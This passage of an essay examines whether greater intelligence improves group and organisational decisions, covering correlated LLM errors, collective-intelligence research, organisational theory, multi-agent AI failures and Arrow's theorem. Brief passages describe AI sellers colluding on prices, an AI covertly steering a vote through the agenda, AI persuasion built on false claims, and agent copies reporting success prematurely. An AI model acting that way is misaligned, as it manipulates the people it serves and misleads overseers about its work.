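Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. People also tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answers, so the 33% baseline exaggerates how unusual the models are.

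In an October 2026 test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A group whose members could recognise a right answer when one of them proposed it, as Hong and Page assume, would have done far better than any single model.

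Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked three AI models, all from different companies, the same 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by

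$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

When the correlation between forecast errors (ρ) is 0.77, averaging three forecasts cuts the error by 15%, and averaging any number cuts it by at most 23%. When ρ is 0.2, averaging three cuts it by 53%. But a high correlation doesn't always indicate poor judgment. Two forecasters who made perfect use of the same evidence would give the same probability, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. Some of the correlation between the models' errors may come from uncertainty that nobody could have resolved.

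### Experiments on small groups

Committee members, unlike voters, have to talk to one another. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a series of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, so the researchers could give each group a single score for collective intelligence. In the first of their two studies, this score correlated at 0.52 with how well the group later played draughts against a computer.

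The score correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found that how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' individual skill did. A Phys.org summary of the study, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified* (2021), describes collaboration as about twice as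 important as individual skill.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, report that three earlier meta-analyses of laboratory and workplace studies found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance. In their own analysis of five samples from the newer research, the correlation was only 0.06. The table shows, for each correlation, the chance that the group with the higher average IQ does better when two groups are picked at random, assuming that both IQ and performance follow a bell curve.

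| Evidence | Correlation with members' average IQ | Chance that the group with the higher average does better |
|---|---|---|
| Rowe and colleagues, five samples | 0.06 | 52% |
| Woolley and colleagues | 0.15 | 55% |
| Three earlier meta-analyses | 0.28 | 59% |
| Bates and Gupta | about 0.9 | 85% |

The studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. The original group tests included typing a text together, which depends mostly on coordination. Bates and Gupta used more conventional intelligence-test questions, where a group may need only one member who sees the answer and can convince the others. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 pairs using only questions with a single right answer, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the members' intelligence and the pair's collective intelligence.

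Many of the studies were also too small to settle the matter. In Woolley's first study, the correlation with average intelligence was 0.19 across only 40 groups, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. Rowe and colleagues calculate that around 80% of the studies they reviewed had too few groups to reliably detect a correlation of the expected size. Random assignment makes a correlation even harder to detect, because the averages of three-person groups vary only 58% as much as the scores of individuals.

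The results also depend on who ran the study. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the collective intelligence factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?* describes one of the independent attempts, in which 86 groups worked together by text chat. Groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another. Intelligence helped people who did the tasks alone, but more intelligent groups did no better than others. Riedl and colleagues' large analysis doesn't resolve this because it combined only the team's own studies, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out in *High-performing teams* (2024). It also measured collaboration while the groups were working, so some groups may have seemed to collaborate well because the task was going well.

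The 0.28 from the earlier meta-analyses is probably the best single estimate for ordinary groups, because they cover the widest range of settings. Intelligence matters much more when a problem has one correct answer that members can recognise. A planning committee faces a few problems of this kind, such as which site floods, and many that are more like planning the shopping trip.

### Facts that only one member knows

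A group can also decide badly because its members never mention what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the candidate with the most good points. In other groups, each member saw only some of that candidate's good points. These groups still had all the facts between them, but only 18% chose the best candidate.

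Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to argue for the candidate they preferred before the discussion, when they had incomplete facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

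More intelligent members could reason better about the facts they hear, but they cannot know which facts the others have left out, though they might think to ask. Copies of an AI could avoid the problem by giving one another everything they have read, but in a large organisation that might be more than any copy could read. If the copies only talk, they may do no better than people. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* that groups of language models also often failed to combine facts that only some of them had.

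### Traders with no intelligence

Good rules can sometimes make up for a lack of ability. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random offers and had no memory or strategy. Their only limit was that buyers never bid more than the good was worth to them and sellers never accepted less than it cost them. The markets reached over 97% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders. Without the limit, the share fell below 50% in one of the five markets.

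A small example shows why random offers can do so well. Three buyers value a good at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers can supply it for £2, £5 and £7. The largest possible total gain is £11, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If nobody trades at a loss and trading continues until no worthwhile trade is left, the total gain is at least £8, or 73% of the maximum. It is usually higher, because the buyer who values the good at £4 can only make low bids, which sellers rarely accept before a higher offer arrives.

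Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat objected in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2007) that refusing to trade at a loss is a rational trader's choice rather than a rule of the market, so the programs had some rationality. They are right, but the programs needed very little of it. A more serious limitation is that Gode and Sunder told each program exactly what the good was worth to it, whereas real buyers have to work this out. The programs' prices were also less reliable than their efficiency. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the programs' average prices come close to the level that balances supply and demand only in special cases. That would be a problem for Hayek's cannery, which relies on the price of tin to decide whether to switch to lacquer.

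Researchers have since replaced random programs with language models. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues had the models trade in an experiment where people usually bid an asset's price far above its known value before the price crashes. The models kept the price close to that value, with only small bubbles.

Other tests were less encouraging. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market of AI shoppers and sellers. The best models came close to the most efficient outcome only when the market's search tool found them the right sellers. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a quick reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers were more likely to keep prices high when they could send one another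 messages. Programs that trade at random cannot form a cartel, so in this respect more capable traders can make a market work worse.

### Intelligence and cooperation

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested whether intelligence helps people sustain cooperation. They sorted volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others who had similar scores. Players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other earned 50. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another.

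Someone who cheats a partner gains 2 points immediately, but can expect 125 points in total instead of 192 if the partner never cooperates again. Cooperation started at similar levels across the groups, then rose in the more intelligent groups and fell in the less intelligent ones, mainly because the more intelligent players responded more consistently when a partner cooperated.

*Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022) found that mixed groups cooperated more overall than groups separated by intelligence, so a society shouldn't necessarily put its most intelligent people together. In mixed groups, the less intelligent players earned more and the more intelligent ones earned less.

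### Do better educated politicians govern better?

Evidence from real governments mostly concerns education, because researchers have intelligence test scores for few politicians. Timothy Besley, Jose Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, studied over 1,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Voters might choose educated leaders when the economy is already doing well, so the economists looked at leaders who died in office or left because of illness. Growth fell more after these departures when the leader was highly educated.

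Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu disagreed in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). Looking at a wider range of outcomes, they found that countries whose leaders had degrees did no better. Among members of the US Congress who narrowly won their elections, those with degrees were no more productive as legislators. In Brazil, where the federal government audited randomly chosen towns, mayors with degrees were no less likely to be corrupt.

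Having a degree depends on family money as well as ability, and it is a poor predictor of whether a mayor is honest. Leaders also share power with parties, officials and courts, which may hide the effect their ability would have if they decided alone. Neither study can show how much a far more able leader would achieve, but Carnes and Lupu's results are a good reason not to choose politicians by their qualifications.

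## Why do organisations of capable people decide badly or fail to act?

Even a very able leader depends on other people to gather the facts, draft the options and carry out the decision. An organisation can do far more than any one of its members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. But the hospital may still take two years to buy a scanner that all its doctors want.

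### Limited minds and divided work

Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), contrasts how people actually decide with the textbook account he criticised, in which a rational person knows every option, works out all the consequences and compares them on a single scale. Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making by people with limited time, attention and ability to calculate.

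Organisations stop searching when they find an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Suppose a woman is selling her house, and offers are spread evenly between £200,000 and £300,000. If she takes the first offer above £280,000, she will wait for five offers on average and get about £290,000. Holding out for £298,000 would bring in about £9,000 more but take fifty offers on average. A superhuman reasoner would also have to wait for offers to arrive, so it would satisfice too, though it might choose a better threshold.

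People also replace a vague goal with one whose results they can see. In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers seemed to agree about the aims and did not seem to be competing for power, but they argued constantly about how to split money between maintenance and play supervisors. The textbook solution is to move money from one to the other until the last dollar does equal good in both, but neither manager could measure that good. The public works manager thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the recreation manager as a place where children play with adult help.

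Simon and a colleague later asked executives to name the main problem facing a company in a business-school case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

Better reasoning would help with this. A very good analyst might compare many parks and estimate how much difference a supervisor makes, which would leave the Milwaukee managers less to argue about. Simon also thought people build large organisations mainly to cope with the limits of their minds, dividing a decision among specialists because nobody can handle all of it. A planner that could handle the whole playground budget would not need two departments.

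### How reports travel upwards

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that an organisation can collect much more information than its leaders have time to absorb. Managers therefore summarise, and every summary leaves something out. If each level of management passes on 90% of what matters, only 59% reaches an office five levels up. Managers also write reports in categories that the organisation chose years earlier, so they struggle to report anything new.

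Summarising information also takes time. In 1993 the economist Roy Radner worked out how quickly managers can combine reports. Suppose each manager can add one figure to a total every hour, and head office wants the sum of 64 figures.

- One manager needs 64 hours.
- Eight managers need 11. Each spends eight hours on eight figures, and they then combine their totals in pairs, which takes three more hours.
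- Sixty-four managers need 7, because they still have to combine their figures in six rounds.

Hiring more managers cannot make this any faster. A thousand times as many figures would add about ten rounds. For an AI system that took a thousandth of a second over each step, the extra delay would be negligible, so machine speed almost removes this limit for facts that people can send as data. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) similarly argues that no human brain could attend to all the information in even a medium-sized business, but that AI can take in much more.

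Hierarchies also save experts' time. In Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare, hard ones to specialists. Suppose 50 clerks in a planning office each receive ten applications a day and can settle 80% of them. They send the other 100 to a specialist, who can answer 100 questions a day. If all 500 applications went to specialists, the office would need five. Garicano and Hubbard estimated in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* that this arrangement raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%.

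When clerks refer hard cases to a specialist, they have to notice which cases are hard. A clerk who wrongly thinks he understands an unusual application will settle it himself, and even a brilliant specialist cannot correct a mistake that never reaches her. Giving every clerk an assistant as good as the specialist would help more. Companies could do this with AI systems, which can be copied, unlike human experts.

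### Solutions looking for problems

In Arrow's and Garicano's accounts, people at least know what the problem is. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) draws on studies of universities to describe organisations in which the goals are unclear, nobody fully understands how the place works, and people drift in and out of decisions. Solutions there often come before problems. Someone with a computer to sell, for example, looks for a department that might need one. The paper compares each decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have.

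They simulated this with ten people, ten decisions and twenty problems. In each period, everybody worked on whichever decision open to them was closest to completion, and each problem moved to a decision by the same rule. The organisation made a decision once people had put in enough effort to deal with all the problems attached to it. Many simulated decisions solved nothing, because people made them before any problem had reached them or after the problems had moved to another decision. A council might similarly approve the riverside hospital because the residents who worried about flooding had gone to a meeting about schools.

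Greater ability helps in Cohen and colleagues' model, which assumes that only 60% of people's effort counts. That leaves 66 useful units of effort out of 110, exactly what the problems require under the heaviest load. People who wasted no effort would have 44 units to spare. But even under the lightest load, when people had three times as much useful effort as the problems required, decisions often solved nothing because the effort went to the wrong place.

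Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts objected in 2001 that the simulation does not match the theory, because the simulated people tend to move between decisions as a group instead of meeting problems by chance. The theory is still a fair description of some meetings. A single planner with a long memory would keep track of the flooding, but it would also have to make sure that the council did.

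### One reviewer or two

Organisations can also make mistakes when everyone pays attention. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the way an organisation combines judgments affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. An organisation could require both of two reviewers to approve a project, or let either of them approve it alone. The table shows the results for these reviewers and for better ones, who approve 95% of good projects and 5% of bad ones.

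| Rule | Ordinary reviewers: good projects approved | Ordinary reviewers: bad projects approved | Better reviewers: good projects approved | Better reviewers: bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 9% | 90.25% | 0.25% |
| Either can approve | 96% | 51% | 99.75% | 9.75% |

The choice between the last two rules matters less when reviewers are better. The share of bad projects approved differs between the two rules by 42 percentage points with ordinary reviewers and by 9.5 points with better ones.

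Even with better reviewers, the approval rule can matter a great deal if one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose half of 100 proposals are good, each good project earns £1 million, and each bad one loses £10 million. If two better reviewers must both approve a project, the approved projects earn £44 million in total, but if either reviewer can approve one alone, they earn only £1 million. With ordinary reviewers, the projects lose £13 million under the first rule and £207 million under the second. A city would want both reviewers to agree before it built a dam, but it would do better to let either approve cheap experiments that occasionally succeed spectacularly.

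Adding reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake. A majority vote among five ordinary reviewers approves 94% of good projects and 16% of bad ones. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) mentions a theorem that engineers can build a perfectly reliable system from unreliable parts, but only with infinitely many parts, and so at infinite cost. Copies of an AI model are cheap, but they tend to make the same mistakes, so a fifth copy adds much less than a fifth independent reviewer.

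An organisation's structure also affects who ends up in charge. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralised. An able person at the top can improve appointments throughout a centralised system, and a poor one can presumably do as much damage, so centralisation makes it more important to choose that person well.

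### Seventy agreements

An approved project still depends on other people to carry it out. In 1966 a US federal agency promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for docks, an aircraft hangar and other projects, which it hoped would create 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed black residents. Three years later it had spent about $3 million and created very few jobs, although almost everyone involved supported the aim. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky counted about 70 separate agreements that the programme needed from federal officials, the port, an airline, the city and others.

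If each agreement has probability *p*, and they are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is

$$P = p^{70}$$

If a plan needs 70 independent agreements and each has a 95% chance, the chance of getting them all is 2.8%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 49%. A planner who is slightly better at getting agreement is therefore far more likely to succeed when a plan needs many agreements.

The formula assumes that each person gets one chance to agree and decides independently. Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982 that real officials ask again, offer something in return, or combine several requests into one deal, and that people are more likely to join a project that others already support. If officials can ask once more after a refusal, with the same 95% chance of agreement, the probability of getting all 70 agreements rises to 84%. If every agreement depends on whether the mayor backs the project,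 the probability could be as high as 95%.

Bowen's objection explains why governments manage to build anything, but asking again takes time. If the agreements have to be reached one after another and each takes three weeks, the series takes four years even if nobody refuses. A much better reasoner could draft the documents in minutes, find agreements that people can negotiate at the same time, and redesign the programme to need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for people to reply.

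### Can a machine talk people round?

Agreements are harder to get when people have something to lose. When an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon be able to supply clean water to struggling cities in poor countries, Fukuyama answered that residents, unions and water mafias block new water systems. He concluded that a superintelligent machine might understand such obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

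That goes too far, because some people have overcome these obstacles. In 1993 Phnom Penh's water authority lost 72% of its water to leaks and theft. Its new director, Ek Sonn Chan, dismissed corrupt staff, installed meters and made powerful customers pay, and about fifteen years later the losses were around 6%. He needed unusual skill, but he also had the prime minister's support and money from foreign donors. Fukuyama himself writes that the missing piece is an implementation plan for a particular city, and a better reasoner should be good at planning. It might figure out, for example, that the union would accept the new system in return for guaranteed jobs, but the union would want that promise to come from somebody with money and authority.

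A machine might also persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts argue for British policies in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win bonuses, raised agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by about 13. Debaters who then practised against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

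In another of their experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by 21. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on people's actions, not just their opinions.

The AI systems won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which were false. Such persuasion could therefore help a bad plan about as much as a good one.

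The effects had also faded five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI systems and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. This matters for a water system, which takes years to build and needs support throughout, though it would matter little if a planner needed only a signature on one particular day.

People also have to be willing to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone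 to talk about politics.

American campaigns ran into the same difficulty in the 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of voters answered its chatbot's text messages. He also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence, since many things affect an election and an advertisement is not a conversation, but the low response rate is hard to dismiss.

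Most of these studies involved strangers with little at stake, so they do not show that an AI could persuade a water mafia to give up its income. The mafia could also use AI to draft its own appeals. Where there is something to offer, bargaining may be a more promising use of intelligence than persuasion, because a good bargain gives people a reason to keep supporting the project after the conversation ends.

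### Teams of AI agents

An organisation staffed by many copies of one AI would not have to persuade its own employees, but it could still fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, identifies 14 kinds of failure in teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The paper sorts these failures into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. The records from this work cover 1,642 attempts by agents in seven different systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

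An early version of the study, summarised in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), covered 150 tasks and reported that teams of agents still did worse than single agents. Clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem, and Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough either. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed."

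*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks failures down into the same 14 categories. Agents repeated steps (15.7%), contradicted their own stated reasoning in what they did (13.2%), or ignored task instructions (11.8%). Missing, incomplete or mistaken checks made up another 17.3%. Agents withheld information in only 0.8% of cases, and ignored what another agent had told them in 1.9%. Unlike Soviet factory managers, who gained by hiding what their factories could do, these agents had nothing to gain by withholding information.

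Agents can still put pressure on one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which mutual criticism eliminated a minority view, much as it might in a committee. In another team, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Whether several AI agents beat one depends largely on whether they can divide the work. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers scored 90% higher than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks, where the helpers could search for different things at once. The system used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Later that year, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.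 Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little or did harm once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This is what we would expect from Simon's account, because dividing work helps most when a problem is too big for one mind. More capable models should therefore need teams less for the tasks that agents do now, though companies will give them larger tasks. Both studies used models from 2025, and today's models are much stronger.

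Copies of one system would avoid several problems that slow human organisations. They have no careers to protect, and if they share an objective, they have no reason to pad requests or guard a department's budget. One copy can pass on its complete notes, whereas a retiring engineer takes much of her skill with her. Copies can also combine reports far faster than Radner's managers.

Other problems would remain. If one copy maintains Milwaukee's playgrounds and another supervises the children, they may have the same argument as the two managers unless somebody gives them a common way to measure results. If a company rewards each copy for finishing its own task, the copies may have a reason to report success too early. Copies running the Oakland programme would still need the port, the airline and the city to agree.

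## Is there one right answer for a smarter mind to find?

Better evidence may change the minds of people who oppose a project because they expect it to fail, but others would oppose it even if it worked as planned. Suppose everyone in the city with the new hospital accepts the same travel times, costs and flood forecasts. If each resident makes one journey, building by the river adds 5.4 million minutes to the majority's travel and saves the easterners 2.4 million. A councillor who wants the riverside site must therefore count a minute of an easterner's time as worth at least 2.25 minutes of anyone else's.

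Good reasoning produces that figure and shows the councillors what they are arguing about. It can also expose inconsistency, as when a councillor finds 2.25 absurd but voted last year for an eastern ambulance station that makes sense only at a rate of 3. She has to give up one of these opinions, though logic does not tell her which. Two other councillors could each be consistent, one using a rate of 1 and the other a rate of 3, and still disagree. Philosophers dispute whether one of them must be mistaken. Even if a superhuman reasoner worked out which, nobody could check its answer against events the way they can check a flood forecast.

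### When people disagree about what the problem is

Many disputes mix facts and aims so closely that people cannot agree on what they are trying to solve. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber called these "wicked problems" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation. They gave the example of poverty. If poverty means low income, its cause may be a weak economy, poor schooling or bad health, and each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. People therefore cannot fully define the problem without leaning towards a solution. They would also never all agree that they had solved it, and planners cannot practise first, because building a motorway changes a city for good.

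Suppose the eastern district has poor health. A surgeon blames the distance to the hospital, an economist blames low wages, and an engineer blames damp housing. A superhuman reasoner could estimate how many deaths each remedy would prevent, which might end much of the argument. Londoners in the 1850s disagreed about whether cholera came from foul air or dirty water, and evidence has since ended nearly all of that disagreement. Rittel and Webber drew their line too sharply in this respect. But the reasoner would still have to ask whether the city wants the fewest deaths overall or wants the east to be as healthy as the centre.

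### A vote that goes round in circles

Voting is the obvious way to settle a conflict of aims. Suppose the city adds a third site, by the airport, and three councillors rank the sites like this.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | central | riverside | airport |
| Brown | riverside | airport | central |
| Clark | airport | central | riverside |

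Adams and Clark prefer the central site to the riverside one, so it wins that vote 2 to 1. Adams and Brown prefer the riverside site to the airport. But Brown and Clark prefer the airport to the central site. Whichever site the council picks, a majority would rather have another. Condorcet, who also proved the jury theorem, discovered this paradox in 1785.

If the council votes on two sites and then votes between the winner and the third, the third site always wins. So whoever sets the order of voting chooses the hospital's site. An AI system asked only to draw up the agenda could do the same, and few people would notice.

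### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's cycle might be a peculiarity of majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes much deeper. He considered every possible rule for turning people's rankings into one ranking for society, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
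2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society always follows.
5. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

The three councillors can show why. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps the fourth, and under it Adams and Clark always get their way when they agree and Brown disagrees.

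1. Adams and Clark both prefer the central site to the riverside, so the rule ranks it higher.
2. If the rule also ranks the central site above the airport, it is following Adams alone, because Brown and Clark prefer the airport.
3. If it does not, the airport is at least level with the central site and therefore above the riverside. Only Clark wants that.

Either way, one person has prevailed against everybody else. By the fifth condition, that person will prevail whenever people are split in the same way over those two sites, and a further step extends this to every pair of options. The same argument shows that any larger group that always gets its way contains a smaller group that also does. By the third condition, the whole council is such a group, so repeating the argument eventually leaves one person who always gets their way, a dictator.

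No amount of reasoning removes this limit. A superhuman system that takes in rankings and gives back a ranking is one of the rules Arrow considered. It might find a rule that rarely causes trouble, but not one that meets all five conditions. Ignoring the rankings and following its own opinion would not help either, because that breaks the third condition whenever everybody disagrees with it.

The theorem does not show that cycles are common. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, leaving out ties, and only 12 produce a cycle. Some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded that "the will of the people" is an illusion. Others think Arrow required too much of a voting rule or allowed it too little information.

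### Ways out

A method named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda uses more of the information in the rankings by having each councillor give three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third. This breaks the fifth condition, because moving the airport up or down a list can change whether the centre beats the riverside. It also rewards people for putting a strong rival last. Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was meant for honest people. The method doesn't settle the council's choice either, because each site gets six points.

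People could also say how much they care. Suppose the councillors give each site a score from 0 to 10.

| Councillor | Central | Riverside | Airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Brown | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Clark | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 15 |

The riverside wins, but only if a point means the same to everyone. If each of Clark's points stands for twice as much benefit as anyone else's, the airport wins with 25 points to 16 for each of the other sites. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not escape Arrow's result unless we can compare those strengths between people. The council could instead grade each site with words such as "good" and "poor" and choose the one with the best middle grade. This needs no exact measurement, but the words still have to mean much the same to everyone.

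Clark has a reason to exaggerate how much the airport site matters to her, but a better reasoner could help by working this out from her life and behaviour. It would still need to know whether to count her distress, her health or the money she stands to lose, which is another question about aims. The planner who valued bread at 3 and cloth at 2 had to answer the same kind of question before calculating anything.

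Arrow's problem also disappears if people's preferences follow certain patterns. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of voters never produces a cycle if the options can be placed along a line, such as budgets of different sizes, and every voter prefers options closer to their favourite. Nobody then ranks the middle one of three options last. In the council, each site is somebody's last choice, so the sites can't be placed on such a line. Discussion can help by getting people to see a question in the same terms, and the encyclopedia cites evidence that it sometimes does. This isn't guaranteed, though, and a councillor who cares about flooding and another who cares about jobs may both have good reasons to keep judging the sites differently.

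Arrow took the list of options as given, and intelligence may help most by adding to it. If someone worked out how to build the central hospital and an emergency clinic across the river for the same money, all three councillors might rank that first.

### Should the knowledgeable rule?

When no such option turns up, somebody has to decide, and Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) argues that not everyone should have a say. Brennan compares voters to a jury. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts, he argues, its verdict has no authority, even if the defendant is guilty. He thinks voters are in the same position because governments impose momentous decisions by force, and he suggests an exam that would exclude badly informed people from voting. He concedes that reasonable people could object to any such exam, but considers universal suffrage the greater injustice.

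Brennan sets a minimum standard, and a voter who meets it keeps the vote even if someone else reasons far better, so a superhuman AI would strengthen this argument less than one might expect. He gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows a clever and reasonable sister, which may be enough to make her a competent voter. A good AI adviser could help everyone meet the standard in the same way, but whoever controlled it would have great influence over the election.

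David Estlund objects that expertise gives nobody a right to rule. This holds outside politics too, since a nutritionist who knows which diet would be good for someone may not force it on them. As Brennan describes his view, Estlund also says any reason for giving people power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Even an exam that identified better-informed voters could fail this test, because those who passed might share hidden biases that did more harm than their knowledge did good.

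That worry applies at least as strongly to an AI system trained by one company. A long record of accurate forecasts could make it unreasonable to doubt the system about floods, but would not show whether it is biased for or against easterners. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He is right about flooding, but when the question is how to weigh the easterners' minutes, a majority vote at least lets either side lose without conceding that its interests count for less. Estlund's requirement has its own problem, though, since reasonable people can object to majority rule too.

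In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy by the quality of its decisions, the same standard used to defend rule by experts. She argues that how well a group decides depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each one is, an idea close to Hong and Page's disputed theorem. In *Democratic Reason*, she concludes that if the whole group is most likely to find the truth, no set of experts within it can claim a right to rule.

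Of the three arguments, hers depends most on how capable the AI is. Rost points out that she assumes minds of broadly the same kind. If one system predicted better than every group of people, her reasoning about truth would favour the system. Inclusive groups would keep an advantage only on what their members know first-hand, such as what a 50-minute journey is like for a woman in labour.

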